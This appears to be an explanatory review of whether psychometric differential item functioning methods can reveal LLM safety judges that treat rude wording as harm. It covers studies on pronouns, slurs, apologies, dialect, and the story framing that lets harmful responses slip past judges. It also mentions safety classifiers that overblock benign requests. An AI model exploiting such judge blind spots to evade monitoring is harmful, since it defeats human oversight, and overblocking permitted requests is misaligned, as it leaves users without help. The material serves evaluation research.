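# Can differential item functioning methods detect LLM judges that mistake toxic wording for harm?

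## Harm, toxic wording and the idea of differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a concept from educational and psychological testing. A test question shows DIF when people who are equally good at what the test measures have different chances of answering it correctly, depending on the group they belong to. Testing organisations use well-developed statistical methods to find such questions. These methods may also suit a newer measuring instrument, the LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) that companies and researchers use to decide whether texts are harmful. The judge's output for one text is called a verdict. The worry is that verdicts depend more on how a text sounds than on what it does.

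Two short texts show the difference between toxic wording and harm. One is a complaint: "The bloody printer has eaten my report again, the useless piece of shit." The other is a script for a phone call: "Good afternoon, Mrs Hall. I am calling from your bank's security team. Would you kindly read me the six-digit code we have just sent you, so that we can keep your savings safe?" Under a policy that prohibits fraud and attacks on people, a judge should pass the complaint, which is foul-mouthed but hurts nobody, and flag the script, which is a polite attempt to steal Mrs Hall's money.

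The complaint has high surface toxicity, meaning wording that sounds hostile or offensive (profanity, slurs, insults, an aggressive tone), whatever the text does or enables. The script has no surface toxicity but a good deal of underlying harm, the property that the verdict is meant to measure. If a judge flagged the complaint and passed the script, both verdicts would be wrong, and surface toxicity would be the obvious explanation. But two texts are not enough to confirm this, because they also differ in topic, length and purpose, and any of these differences could have affected the verdicts.

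### What a judge receives and returns

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which a judge receives a text and a written safety policy and labels the text safe or unsafe. The paper splits this task into two steps. The judge first identifies which category of harm the text touches, if any, and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that assessment. In the paper's example, the remark that women have historically been discriminated against falls under "violence and hate", but it is neutral information, so its severity is low and it is safe under the policy. Toxic wording could interfere at either step, by inflating the judge's estimate of severity or by influencing the decision after that estimate is made.

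Other judges return a number. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, surveyed the prompts that researchers give to judges of model responses and found yes/no formats, scores from 1 to 10, and five-level ratings with a written justification. The prompts also define harm differently. One treats toxicity itself as a harm, asking for content free from racism, sexism, toxicity and danger, among other things. Another calls a response unsafe only if it contains harmful content that answers the request and gives specific details. Yang and colleagues count a response as harmful when it is unsafe, relevant to the harmful request and useful for it, and they argue that searching for explicitly harmful keywords is not enough. Underlying harm therefore always means harm as some rubric or policy defines it. Flagging the printer complaint is a clear error under a policy about fraud and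 attacks on people, but it might be correct under a rubric that forbids toxicity as such.

A judge may not apply the definition of harm it is given. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges and found that they mostly kept to their own boundary between safe and unsafe when the policy in the prompt differed from it. A judge that flags rude but harmless texts may therefore be applying a different definition of harm, one that includes rudeness.

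Many verdicts from LLM judges become benchmark scores. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses an ensemble of fine-tuned LLMs to label each of the tested system's responses as violating or nonviolating. People rate a small percentage of the responses to check the ensemble. The benchmark then converts the labels into grades, overall and for each hazard. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, usually reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks whose output a judge calls harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such verdicts with human labels and found that the reported rates were often badly inflated. Its correction multiplies the rate by the judge's precision, the probability that a flagged response is harmful. If a judge flags 40 responses in 100 and half of the flags are wrong,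 the corrected rate is 20%.

LLM judges are also used as filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models that classify user messages and model outputs against a policy the developer supplies, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that the developer's own definitions and thresholds guide the classification. A filter's mistaken flags affect users. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that the safety classifiers on its Fable 5.1 model would continue to block some benign requests because of a deliberately wide margin around cybersecurity. Rude wording was not the cause, but a filter that reacted to swearing would also block benign requests, mostly from people who swear.

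Developers also use safety scores to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this with a "safe completion rate", the share of responses that its policies do not disallow, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. Even comparisons within a single table can mislead if the grader responds to tone. If two models give equally harmless answers but one has a coarser style, that model will get a worse score, and the score will not show that style caused the difference.

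Several studies suggest that judges respond to tone and to malicious-sounding language. It is harder to show that they do so when harm is equal, because toxic wording and harm rise together in most collections of text. For example, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) prints a prompt used to have a model, Grok 4.1, write sentences on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5, with an example for each level. The level 1 example describes the night sky. Level 3 is a demeaning opinion about trans people in mild words, level 4 is open contempt with a slur, and level 5 is an obscenity together with a claim that outsiders are an inferior race. A judge that tracked only crude language would put these sentences in nearly the same order as a judge that tracked only hatefulness, so both judges' scores would agree with the scale.

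### The same problem in educational testing

Test makers faced this problem long before LLMs existed. A math exam is meant to measure mathematical ability, which is a latent variable, meaning that it can't be observed directly and must be inferred from responses to several questions, called items. If one group of candidates does better than another on an item, the groups may differ in mathematical ability, or the item may be harder for one group even when ability is equal.

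To tell these apart, an analyst compares members of two groups who have the same ability: a reference group, which is the basis for comparison, and a focal group, for which the item may work differently. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) described the procedures used at the Educational Testing Service, the American testing organisation, starting from the need to "compare the comparable". A difference in performance on the item that remains after this matching is DIF. A difference between the groups in ability itself is called impact and does not indicate a flaw in the item.

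Suppose two schools each enter 100 pupils for a test on fractions. School A has taught fractions for a term longer, so 80 of its pupils are strong at fractions and 20 are weak, while school B has 30 strong pupils and 70 weak ones. One item is a bare calculation, and another presents the same calculation as a question about cricket scores. Only school B plays cricket.

| Pupils who pass | School A | School B |
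|---|---|---|
| Bare calculation, strong pupils | 64 of 80 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Bare calculation, weak pupils | 8 of 20 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Bare calculation, all pupils | 72% | 52% |
| Cricket question, strong pupils | 48 of 80 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Cricket question, weak pupils | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Cricket question, all pupils | 52% | 52% |

On the bare calculation, school A's pass rate is 20 points higher, but the item is fair because strong pupils pass at the same rate in both schools, and so do weak ones. The whole gap is impact, the legitimate result of an extra term's teaching. On the cricket question, the two schools have identical pass rates, but at each level of ability school A's pupils pass at a rate 20 points lower. Their advantage in fractions exactly offsets this disadvantage in the overall rates. Raw pass rates are misleading in both cases,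 and only comparing pupils of the same ability shows whether the item is fair.

For harmfulness verdicts, underlying harm corresponds to ability and a flag corresponds to a correct answer. Plainly worded texts are the reference group, and toxically worded texts are the focal group. If a judge flags 70% of the toxically worded texts and 30% of the plainly worded ones, the gap may be pure impact, meaning a real difference in harm between the groups, because hateful people often use toxic wording. Equal flag rates would not rule out that the judge mistakes toxic wording for harm. The analogy is imperfect because a text does not take a test, but it is adequate for stating the idea.

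### Uniform and nonuniform DIF

DIF is uniform when the shift between the groups is the same at every level of the latent variable, as in the cricket question, and nonuniform when the shift varies with the level. The cricket question would have nonuniform DIF if strong pupils at school A could work out the rules of cricket from it and weak pupils could not, because the 20-point penalty would then affect only the weak pupils.

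"The same shift" needs a scale, and the usual one comes from a model that Zhang and Andersson (2026), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*, give in a more general form. For a yes/no response and a single latent variable θ (the Greek letter theta), it reduces to

P(X = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ + b))).

Here X = 1 means that the judge flags the text, and θ is the text's underlying harm. The intercept b sets how readily the judge flags texts, and the slope a sets how steeply its flag rate rises with harm. Uniform DIF means that the two groups have different intercepts but the same slope, while nonuniform DIF means that their slopes differ as well. A change in b shifts the log-odds of a flag (the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag) by the same amount for every text, but the effect in percentage points depends on how likely the text was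 to be flagged before the change.

A hypothetical judge might have a = 1 and b = 0 for plainly worded texts. Toxic wording could raise its intercept to 1 and either leave its slope unchanged or halve it.

| Underlying harm (θ) | Flag rate, plain wording | Toxic wording, uniform DIF | Toxic wording, nonuniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (low) | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 0 (middling) | 50% | 73% | 73% |
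| 2 (high) | 88% | 95% | 88% |

In the uniform case, the judge is somewhat more likely to flag a rude text than an equally harmful polite one, at every level of harm. In the nonuniform case, the judge treats severe texts alike however they are worded, but it flags half of the nearly harmless rude texts. The nonuniform judge is much worse for someone running a filter, and an audit restricted to seriously harmful texts would not detect its bias.

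### Measurement invariance

The condition that rules out DIF of either type is measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* credits the general formal definition to the psychometrician Mellenbergh, and it fits on one line:

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ).

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". X is the observed response, either a pupil's right or wrong answer on a test or a judge's verdict on a text. θ is the latent variable, either the pupil's ability or the text's underlying harm. "Group" indicates whether the pupil attends school A or B, or whether the text's wording is plain or toxic. The left side is the probability of a response given both θ and the group, and the right side is the probability given θ alone. The equation holds when the two sides are equal for every value of θ and every group. Once the harm of a text is fixed, knowing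 that it is full of swearwords should not help anyone predict the verdict.

The equation allows for impact. As Zhang and Andersson point out, the group may be related to θ, but it must not affect the response except through θ. Toxically worded texts can therefore be more harmful on average, and a judge can flag more of them, without violating invariance. The equation is hard to apply because θ appears on both sides and nobody observes it. On a school test, an analyst can estimate a pupil's ability from dozens of other items. For the harm in a text, most of the practical difficulty is in finding a measure that does not itself depend on the wording.

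### What a DIF flag establishes

A DIF analysis flags an item when it finds a statistical pattern that calls for an explanation. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a study of a postgraduate admission test in Saudi Arabia, treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias, since a claim of bias is a theory about why the pattern arose. Wyman and Zhang (2026), in *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, instead use "measurement bias" in a purely statistical sense, for any breach of invariance. The first, narrower usage is safer for harmfulness verdicts, where "biased" sounds like a finding of fault.

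*Child development with the D-score* considers climbing stairs as a developmental milestone. Two children of equal ability may differ in their chances of passing this item because one of them grew up in a place with few stairs to practise on. If that child fails, the result is correct about stair climbing and misleading only as evidence of general development. Whether to drop the item depends on what the score is for. Toxic wording raises the same kind of question, since a slur aimed at a reader may be part of the harm rather than just a matter of style.

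Some flags result from large samples or a flawed statistical model. Wyman and Zhang warn that with enough respondents, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. An LLM judge can produce hundreds of thousands of verdicts, so the size of a shift deserves more attention than its significance. From a rough search of the literature, Wyman and Zhang estimate that only about 1.6% of empirical DIF publications report an effect size. The model behind the analysis can also be wrong. In reading tests, several items often share one passage, and pupils who know its subject do better on all of them. Zhang and Andersson found that an analysis can report DIF too often if it ignores group differences in how strongly such shared material affects responses. Texts drawn from the same forum, or written from the same template, could plausibly cause a similar problem.

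No published study appears to have run a DIF analysis of harmfulness verdicts with surface toxicity as the grouping variable. The closest studies group texts by the identity they target or by a single feature of wording, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related psychometric model to LLMs as raters of online comments. It is still an open question whether toxic wording changes the verdict when harm is equal, and whether DIF methods can show it.

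## Experiments on whether judges respond to wording instead of harm

The largest experiment on this question, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), compared LLM verdicts with human labels on 1.25 million news comments. It found that the models treat addressing somebody as "you" as a sign of toxicity, although the word itself is not toxic. Studies of slurs and swearing are smaller, and most do less to hold harm constant. Experiments on other surface features, such as narrative style or an apology, tend to show the opposite error, in which a judge misses harm because the text sounds mild.

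### Second-person address

The comments come from Civil Comments, an archive in which crowd workers read each comment on its own and rated its toxicity. Most comments had four raters. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that standard. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question the raters had answered, with the same definitions, and looked at how it judged the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic.

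Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no second-person words (such as "you" or "your") and 51% of those that contained four or more. The increase was much smaller for human raters. The study picked one rater at random for each comment and compared that rater's vote with the majority of the others. These raters wrongly flagged 6% of comments with no second-person words and 10% of those with four or more.

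An odds ratio puts the two increases on one scale. Haiku's odds of a flag rise from 12/88 to 51/49, and the single human rater's rise from 6/94 to 10/90. The odds ratios, calculated from unrounded rates, are about 7.5 for Haiku and 1.8 for the rater. In the logistic model of the previous section, these ratios correspond to raising the intercept b by about 2.0 for Haiku and 0.6 for the rater.

This comparison has most of the parts of a DIF analysis. The crowd's label is the matching variable, comments without "you" are the reference group, comments with four or more are the focal group, and the flag is the response. The matching is weak because "non-toxic" covers both friendly reading tips and comments that one rater in four found toxic. Comments that address someone may tend to be ruder within that range, in which case some of the odds ratio reflects impact rather than DIF. But a stricter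 match does not shrink the odds ratio. Among comments that no rater had voted toxic or given a label such as "insult", Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8.3% in the reference group to 42.9% in the focal group, an odds ratio of about 8.3. The rise also appeared within each of five bands of comment length.

To test whether the pronouns themselves cause the flags, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on. Haiku labelled each edited comment in the same batch as its original. For example, it labelled the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Yue and Vance also made the reverse edit on comments that contained "they" but not "you".

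| Comments edited | Haiku's flag rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic replies deep in a thread, "you" to "they" | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| Non-toxic comments that open a thread, "you" to "they" | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Toxic comments, "you" to "they" | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Non-toxic replies deep in a thread, "they" to "you" | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-toxic comments that open a thread, "they" to "you" | 17.0% | 22.1% |

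Removing "you" makes flags less common and adding it makes them more common, which is good evidence that the word has an effect of its own. Removing it divides the odds of a flag by about 1.6 for non-toxic replies deep in a thread and by about 1.5 for toxic comments. The similarity of these effects looks more like uniform than nonuniform DIF, although the figure for non-toxic comments that open a thread is only 1.2.

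These effects are much smaller than the raw odds ratio of 7.6. Applying the rule to non-toxic comments that had four or more second-person words lowered Haiku's flag rate by 12 points, less than a third of the 39-point gap between such comments and those with none. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other features of comments that address someone, such as disagreement or a pointed question, which changing the pronouns doesn't remove. A DIF analysis of the unedited comments would attribute the entire gap to the grouping variable.

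The experiment also assumes that the edit leaves harm unchanged, and no human rated the edited comments. The assumption is safe for the reading tip. It is less safe for another comment in the study, "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which insults the reader in one version and an absent third party in the other. (None of its raters called the original toxic.)

The bias can produce a false finding about online conversation. Second-person words appear in 23% of non-toxic comments that open a thread and in 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's labels therefore show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points. On a 5% sample of the corpus, rewriting every "you" removed two thirds of this distortion.

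A routine check of the judge against human labels would not reveal the problem. Such checks usually report overall agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends on how many comments the judge gets wrong in each direction, not on which ones. Suppose two judges catch every toxic comment and each wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless ones. If one spreads its mistakes evenly and the other makes all of them on comments that say "you", their kappas are still identical. Yue and Vance prove a general version of this. A judge with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could show any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The LLMs in the study had kappas between 0.10 and 0.33.

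Across all the LLMs and older classifiers in the study, higher agreement with the crowd, measured by kappa, usually went with less distortion of the trend. Among the seven LLMs, however, the two that agreed best with the crowd also distorted the trend most.

All seven LLMs flagged news comments containing "you" too often. When each one flagged as many comments as the crowd did, it flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words between 3.3 and 5.1 times as often as those with none. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the distortion of the trend slightly worse, and extended reasoning made it much worse. The effect was smaller on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. Given each forum's own definition of abuse or hate, Haiku flagged harmless comments there 3 to 8 percentage points more often if they contained "you". In conversations between people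 and chatbots, a second-person word made almost no difference. Many safety judges rate such conversations, so the result for news comments may not apply to them.

### Slurs, profanity and hate without either

The word "you" is a surface feature, but it isn't toxic wording. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) comes closest to a DIF comparison for toxic wording itself. The study took comments labeled benign, split them by whether they contained offensive terms, and asked GPT-4o whether each one was toxic. GPT-4o wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms. A DIF analysis would make the same comparison at the bottom of the harm scale. The study does not extend the comparison to harmful texts, so it doesn't show whether the shift is uniform across levels of harm.

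Two details of the design limit the conclusions. GPT-4o-mini, a related model, sorted the comments, so the groups reflect one LLM's idea of what is offensive. Also, about half of all the wrong flags fell on comments with no offensive terms, because wrong flags were still common in that group. A judge that ignored rude words would therefore still make many of these mistakes.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility, are a harder case. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested several models on real uses of three slurs. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. The inputs were standalone remarks, so classifying them as requests did not suit them. Still, a model that flags every harmless use does not distinguish a slur used as an attack from one used as a greeting. The study found no consistent advantage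 for specialised moderation models over general-purpose ones.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both false alarms and missed hate. They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, and its multilingual successor, which together cover eleven languages. One set of cases contained harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. These sentences mention identity groups, quote hate to object to it, negate a hateful statement, or swear without hatred. The English version also included reclaimed slurs. The other set contained implicit hate, statements that demean a group without any slur, profanity or explicit insult. A system that relied on vocabulary would tend to flag the first set and pass the second.

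The study tested a keyword list, a conventional toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are LLMs trained to screen text for safety. The guard models were PolyGuard and the small and large versions of Qwen3Guard. Most of the learned systems told the sets apart best in English, and Arabic was among the worst languages.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | English: ranking | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Arabic: ranking |
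|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% | 0.43 | 4% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 | 44% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 41% | 15% | 0.73 | 43% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 29% | 63% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 |
| Native-speaker annotators | – | – | 0.99 | – | – | 0.86 |

The ranking column is needed because a system can have a low error rate of one kind and a high rate of the other. A system that flags everything misses no hateful cases but wrongly flags every harmless one, and PolyGuard's English results partly fit this pattern. For the classifier and the guard models, the ranking figure is the probability that the system scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one, regardless of the threshold for flagging. A figure of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The keyword list and the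 human annotators give only yes or no, so their figure is the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases.

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 performed reliably worse than individual native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators themselves labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, with an average ranking score of 0.81 against 0.65, but did little or no better in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script.

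Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems decide largely on form, which goes a little further than the evidence. Guard models are built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but the study gave them isolated statements about social groups. The harmless and hateful cases are also not matched pairs. They differ in topic, sentence structure and vocabulary, and any of these differences could make them hard to rank. A DIF analysis needs texts that are equally harmful but worded differently, whereas this study's texts differ in harm and their wording suggests the opposite of how harmful they are. The results show that these systems separate the two sets less well than people do. Reliance on vocabulary is a plausible reason, but the authors have a commercial interest in that explanation, since all three have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors of harmful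 behaviour.

"Toxic wording" may also be too broad a category. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the original HateCheck study in 2021 tested four earlier systems, which handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but got only 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs right. A judge with that profile would pass the complaint about the printer but flag a friendly use of a slur. An analysis that put both kinds of text in one focal group would average a large effect with a negligible one.

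*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of LLM moderators, includes another example of a model missing mildly worded harm. OLMo-2-7B passed a sentence with no slurs or profanity that proposed banning disabled children from public schools, while Gemma-2-9B flagged it. The benchmark's four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Wording doesn't explain all of these misses, because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm and some of the items it missed fall outside them.

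*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service that rarely over-flagged. It flagged only 1.3% of English texts that were harmless but resembled harm, though it missed about one in nine harmful texts. The misses were concentrated in third-party reports of somebody else's harmful behaviour, and the service failed to flag more than a third of those.

Sometimes the rubric requires judges to respond to wording. *CARE* (2026), a paper on combining the scores of several judges, includes a prompt for rating toxicity from 0 to 9, with instructions to focus on the literal wording and penalise extreme vulgarity.

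### Style, apologies and dialect

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful according to human annotators, and had an LLM change their style but keep their content. The LLM rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the judges' verdicts, and their labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases. This check, which the rewriting of "you" lacked, makes it reasonable to treat harm as constant. Four open safety judges rated every version.

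| Harmful responses missed | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Bullet points hardly affected the judges. Storytelling made three of the four miss more harm, by as much as 24 percentage points. These three also flagged fewer harmless responses when these were written as stories, so the narrative style seems to have made them less likely to flag anything. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged more harmless responses in story form, 18% against 12% of the originals. The sample has only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's rise in missed harm from 2% to 12% amounts to five responses, and HarmBench's 24-point rise to twelve.

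Judge error also varies with the model that wrote the text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model's outputs to 58% for another's.

A single polite sentence can have a similar effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested eleven judges that compare two responses and name the safer one or declare a tie. In the simplest test, the two responses gave identical answers, but one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not answer. A judge that compared only the content would call every pair a tie.

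The study scored each judge by how often it chose the response with the apology minus how often it chose the one without. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 out of a possible 100, so it almost always called the apologetic version safer. Eight other judges scored between 39 and 83. Command R Plus was nearly unaffected at −2, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology, at −49. Most judges therefore err by giving harmful text credit for polite wording.

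Identical pairs exaggerate the problem, because the apology is the only difference between the two responses. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the experimenters added the apology to one model's responses. That model's win rate changed by an average of 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and by more than 2 points for nine of the eleven judges. Such a shift could easily reverse a close comparison between two models. Lengthening the responses without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, so judges do not react to every change in wording.

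Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that agreement with human annotators was a poor guide to robustness. In their hypothetical example, if 80% of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge that merely looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. In their data, larger models generally agreed with annotators more than smaller ones did but were not consistently more robust. A majority vote of three judges with opposing biases reduced the effects but did not remove them. All eleven judges belong to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the sizes of the effects may be out of date, but the method would work equally well on current models.

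Dialect is another feature that can change while the meaning stays roughly the same. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) took statements about social groups, already rated for toxicity by people, and produced versions in 60 language varieties, mostly by machine translation and by rules that imitate dialect grammar. Three open LLMs rated each version from 1 to 5. Consistency was defined as 100% minus the average absolute difference between a model's accuracy on the standard variety and its accuracy on each dialect. Two models scored above 98%, and the third, a version of Mistral NeMo, scored about 92%. The 2025 version of the paper covers five models and again finds them sensitive to dialect, but finds that poor agreement with people is the larger problem.

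High consistency on this measure can hide bias against a dialect, because the measure ignores the direction of errors. Suppose a judge rates half of the standard-language statements correctly and the rest too low, and rates half of the dialect statements correctly and the rest too high. Its consistency is 100%, although it treats the dialect far more harshly. Accuracy this low is realistic, since the models in the 2024 version matched the human ratings only about 49% of the time. Older work suggests that dialect is rated more harshly. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Those were conventional classifiers, not LLM judges, and the bias came partly from the human labels in their training data.

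### Overt and subtle harm

A judge can also rate obvious harms well but subtle ones badly. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLMs rate responses to two kinds of request. The first involved overt harms such as violence. The second asked for advice or decisions in areas such as credit, visas and hiring, where a confident answer without a warning may be harmful even though nothing in it sounds dangerous.

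The study measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When judges rated whether English responses were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the overt harms and −0.04 for the advice. The judges still gave the same verdict on 74% of advice responses, but judges can agree this often by chance when most verdicts are "safe". For example, two judges that each randomly call 95% of responses safe will agree about 90% of the time.

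Some of this disagreement is unrelated to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice at all, which is a different definition of harm. The comparison also favours the overt category because the model that wrote the responses mostly refused the violent requests or answered with standard disclaimers, and judges can easily agree that a refusal is safe.

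For the advice, the study tested wording more directly by producing ten paraphrases of each response, including a formal version, a chatty one and one with the verdict at the end. Safety verdicts matched across these versions 78% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85% for Haiku 4.5. The other four judges were above 97%, largely because they called nearly everything safe. Some paraphrases may have changed the advice itself as well as its wording. One made the endorsement stronger and another made it more cautious, and an enthusiastic recommendation to lend to a doubtful borrower is arguably worse advice than a hesitant one. The study collected no human safety labels, so it cannot show which of two conflicting verdicts was wrong, or whether a change of tone led to more false flags or more missed harm.

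## Who is the test taker, who is the item and what is the group

Psychometricians developed DIF for people who answer test questions, so it isn't obvious how an LLM judge fits. The judge resembles both a pupil, because it answers a question, and an examiner, because it marks a text. An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as a test taker, what counts as an item and which groups to compare.

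| Design | Test takers | Items | Groups | Meaning of DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Judges as items | Texts | Judges, or the questions in a rubric | Plain and toxic wording | A judge or question treats equally harmful texts differently |
| (b) Judges as raters | Texts | Rubric questions, which the judges answer | Plain and toxic wording | A judge is stricter with one style of wording |
| (c) Language models as test takers | Language models | Benchmark questions | Developers, for example, or humans and chatbots | A question is easier for one group than for an equally able group |

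Only (a) and (b) can show whether a judge mistakes toxic wording for harm, because they are the only ones in which the grouping variable describes the text the judge reads.

### Judges as items or as raters

When judges are the items, a text "passes" an item if the judge flags it, and harm takes the place of ability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. The texts take the student's place, and the items are variants of the judge's prompt, such as a version with a typo and a paraphrase. Text j has a latent quality θⱼ, and the probability that prompt p gives it a score of at least k is

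P(Yₚⱼ ≥ k | θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))).

The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which the judge becomes likely to give a score of k or higher, and αₚ sets how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad ones. If θ stood for harm instead of quality, DIF would mean that α or β depended on wording. For example, a judge might start giving rude texts a 4 at a lower level of harm than polite ones.

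Prompt variants suit the paper's purpose of checking a judge's consistency, but they would be poor items for a DIF analysis. The analysis detects DIF in one item by comparing it with the others, so if swearing inflates every variant's harm scores by the same amount, the model will estimate that rude texts are more harmful. Different judges make better items, provided they don't all share the fault. Rubric questions can also show where a problem lies. If a judge answers separate questions about threats and insults, the analysis may show that swearing distorts only the answers about threats.

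The rater design models the judge and the question separately. *Rating the Raters* does this with a many-facet Rasch model, in which a rating depends on the comment, the survey question and the rater. It also adds a term for each pairing of rater and question, which measures how much the rater's severity on that question differs from their usual severity. A similar term for rater and wording would show whether a particular judge becomes stricter when a text is rude. This design needs several judges and several questions, but it can distinguish a badly written question from a judge that is unusually strict about rude wording.

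### Language models as test takers

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, used the third design. The test takers were 192 language models, and the items were 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. A model passed an item by giving the response its benchmark rewards. That usually meant refusing a harmful request, but on OR-Bench-Hard it meant answering a harmless request that looks harmful.

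Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance in the LLMs' abilities. LLMs that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of about −0.7, so refusing indiscriminately could raise an LLM's average score. The researchers also used the fitted statistical model to identify LLMs that had been told to be extra cautious on selected items. A statistic for improbable response patterns detected at least 80% of these cases, at a false-positive rate of 10%.

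None of this tests the judges, which only supply the scores. On four of the eight benchmarks, an LLM decides whether a model has passed. If that LLM marks down coarse answers, the model that wrote them gets a lower ability estimate, and the analysis cannot show that style was the reason.

The same limit applies when researchers add a DIF analysis. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) treats humans as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. In the study, 931 students took a 22-question chemistry test, and more than 4,800 people took a 40-question section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. The researchers matched respondents by their score on the other questions, and logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. On one chemistry question, which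 follows a solution through several changes of concentration, the chatbots were right 92% of the time and the students 43%. On another, which relies on reading microscopic models of solutions, the chatbots were right 48% of the time and the students 92%.

Their check for false alarms would work equally well for a judge. They replaced the chatbots with random samples of humans, so no real group difference remained, and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression never flagged a question on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the runs. Answers to these three barely correlated with scores on the rest of the test. An auditor could similarly split the plainly worded texts at random into two groups, and any DIF between them would be a false alarm.

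Zeinfeld and colleagues also applied a second method, Mantel-Haenszel, which compares the groups within bands of ability. The two methods gave opposite results about which group the question favoured for all 20 questions that both flagged. Zeinfeld and colleagues took this as a reason to look for statistical artefacts, but such complete disagreement looks more like a reversed sign in one of the analyses. The same mistake in an audit of LLM judges would make prejudice against rude texts look like leniency towards them.

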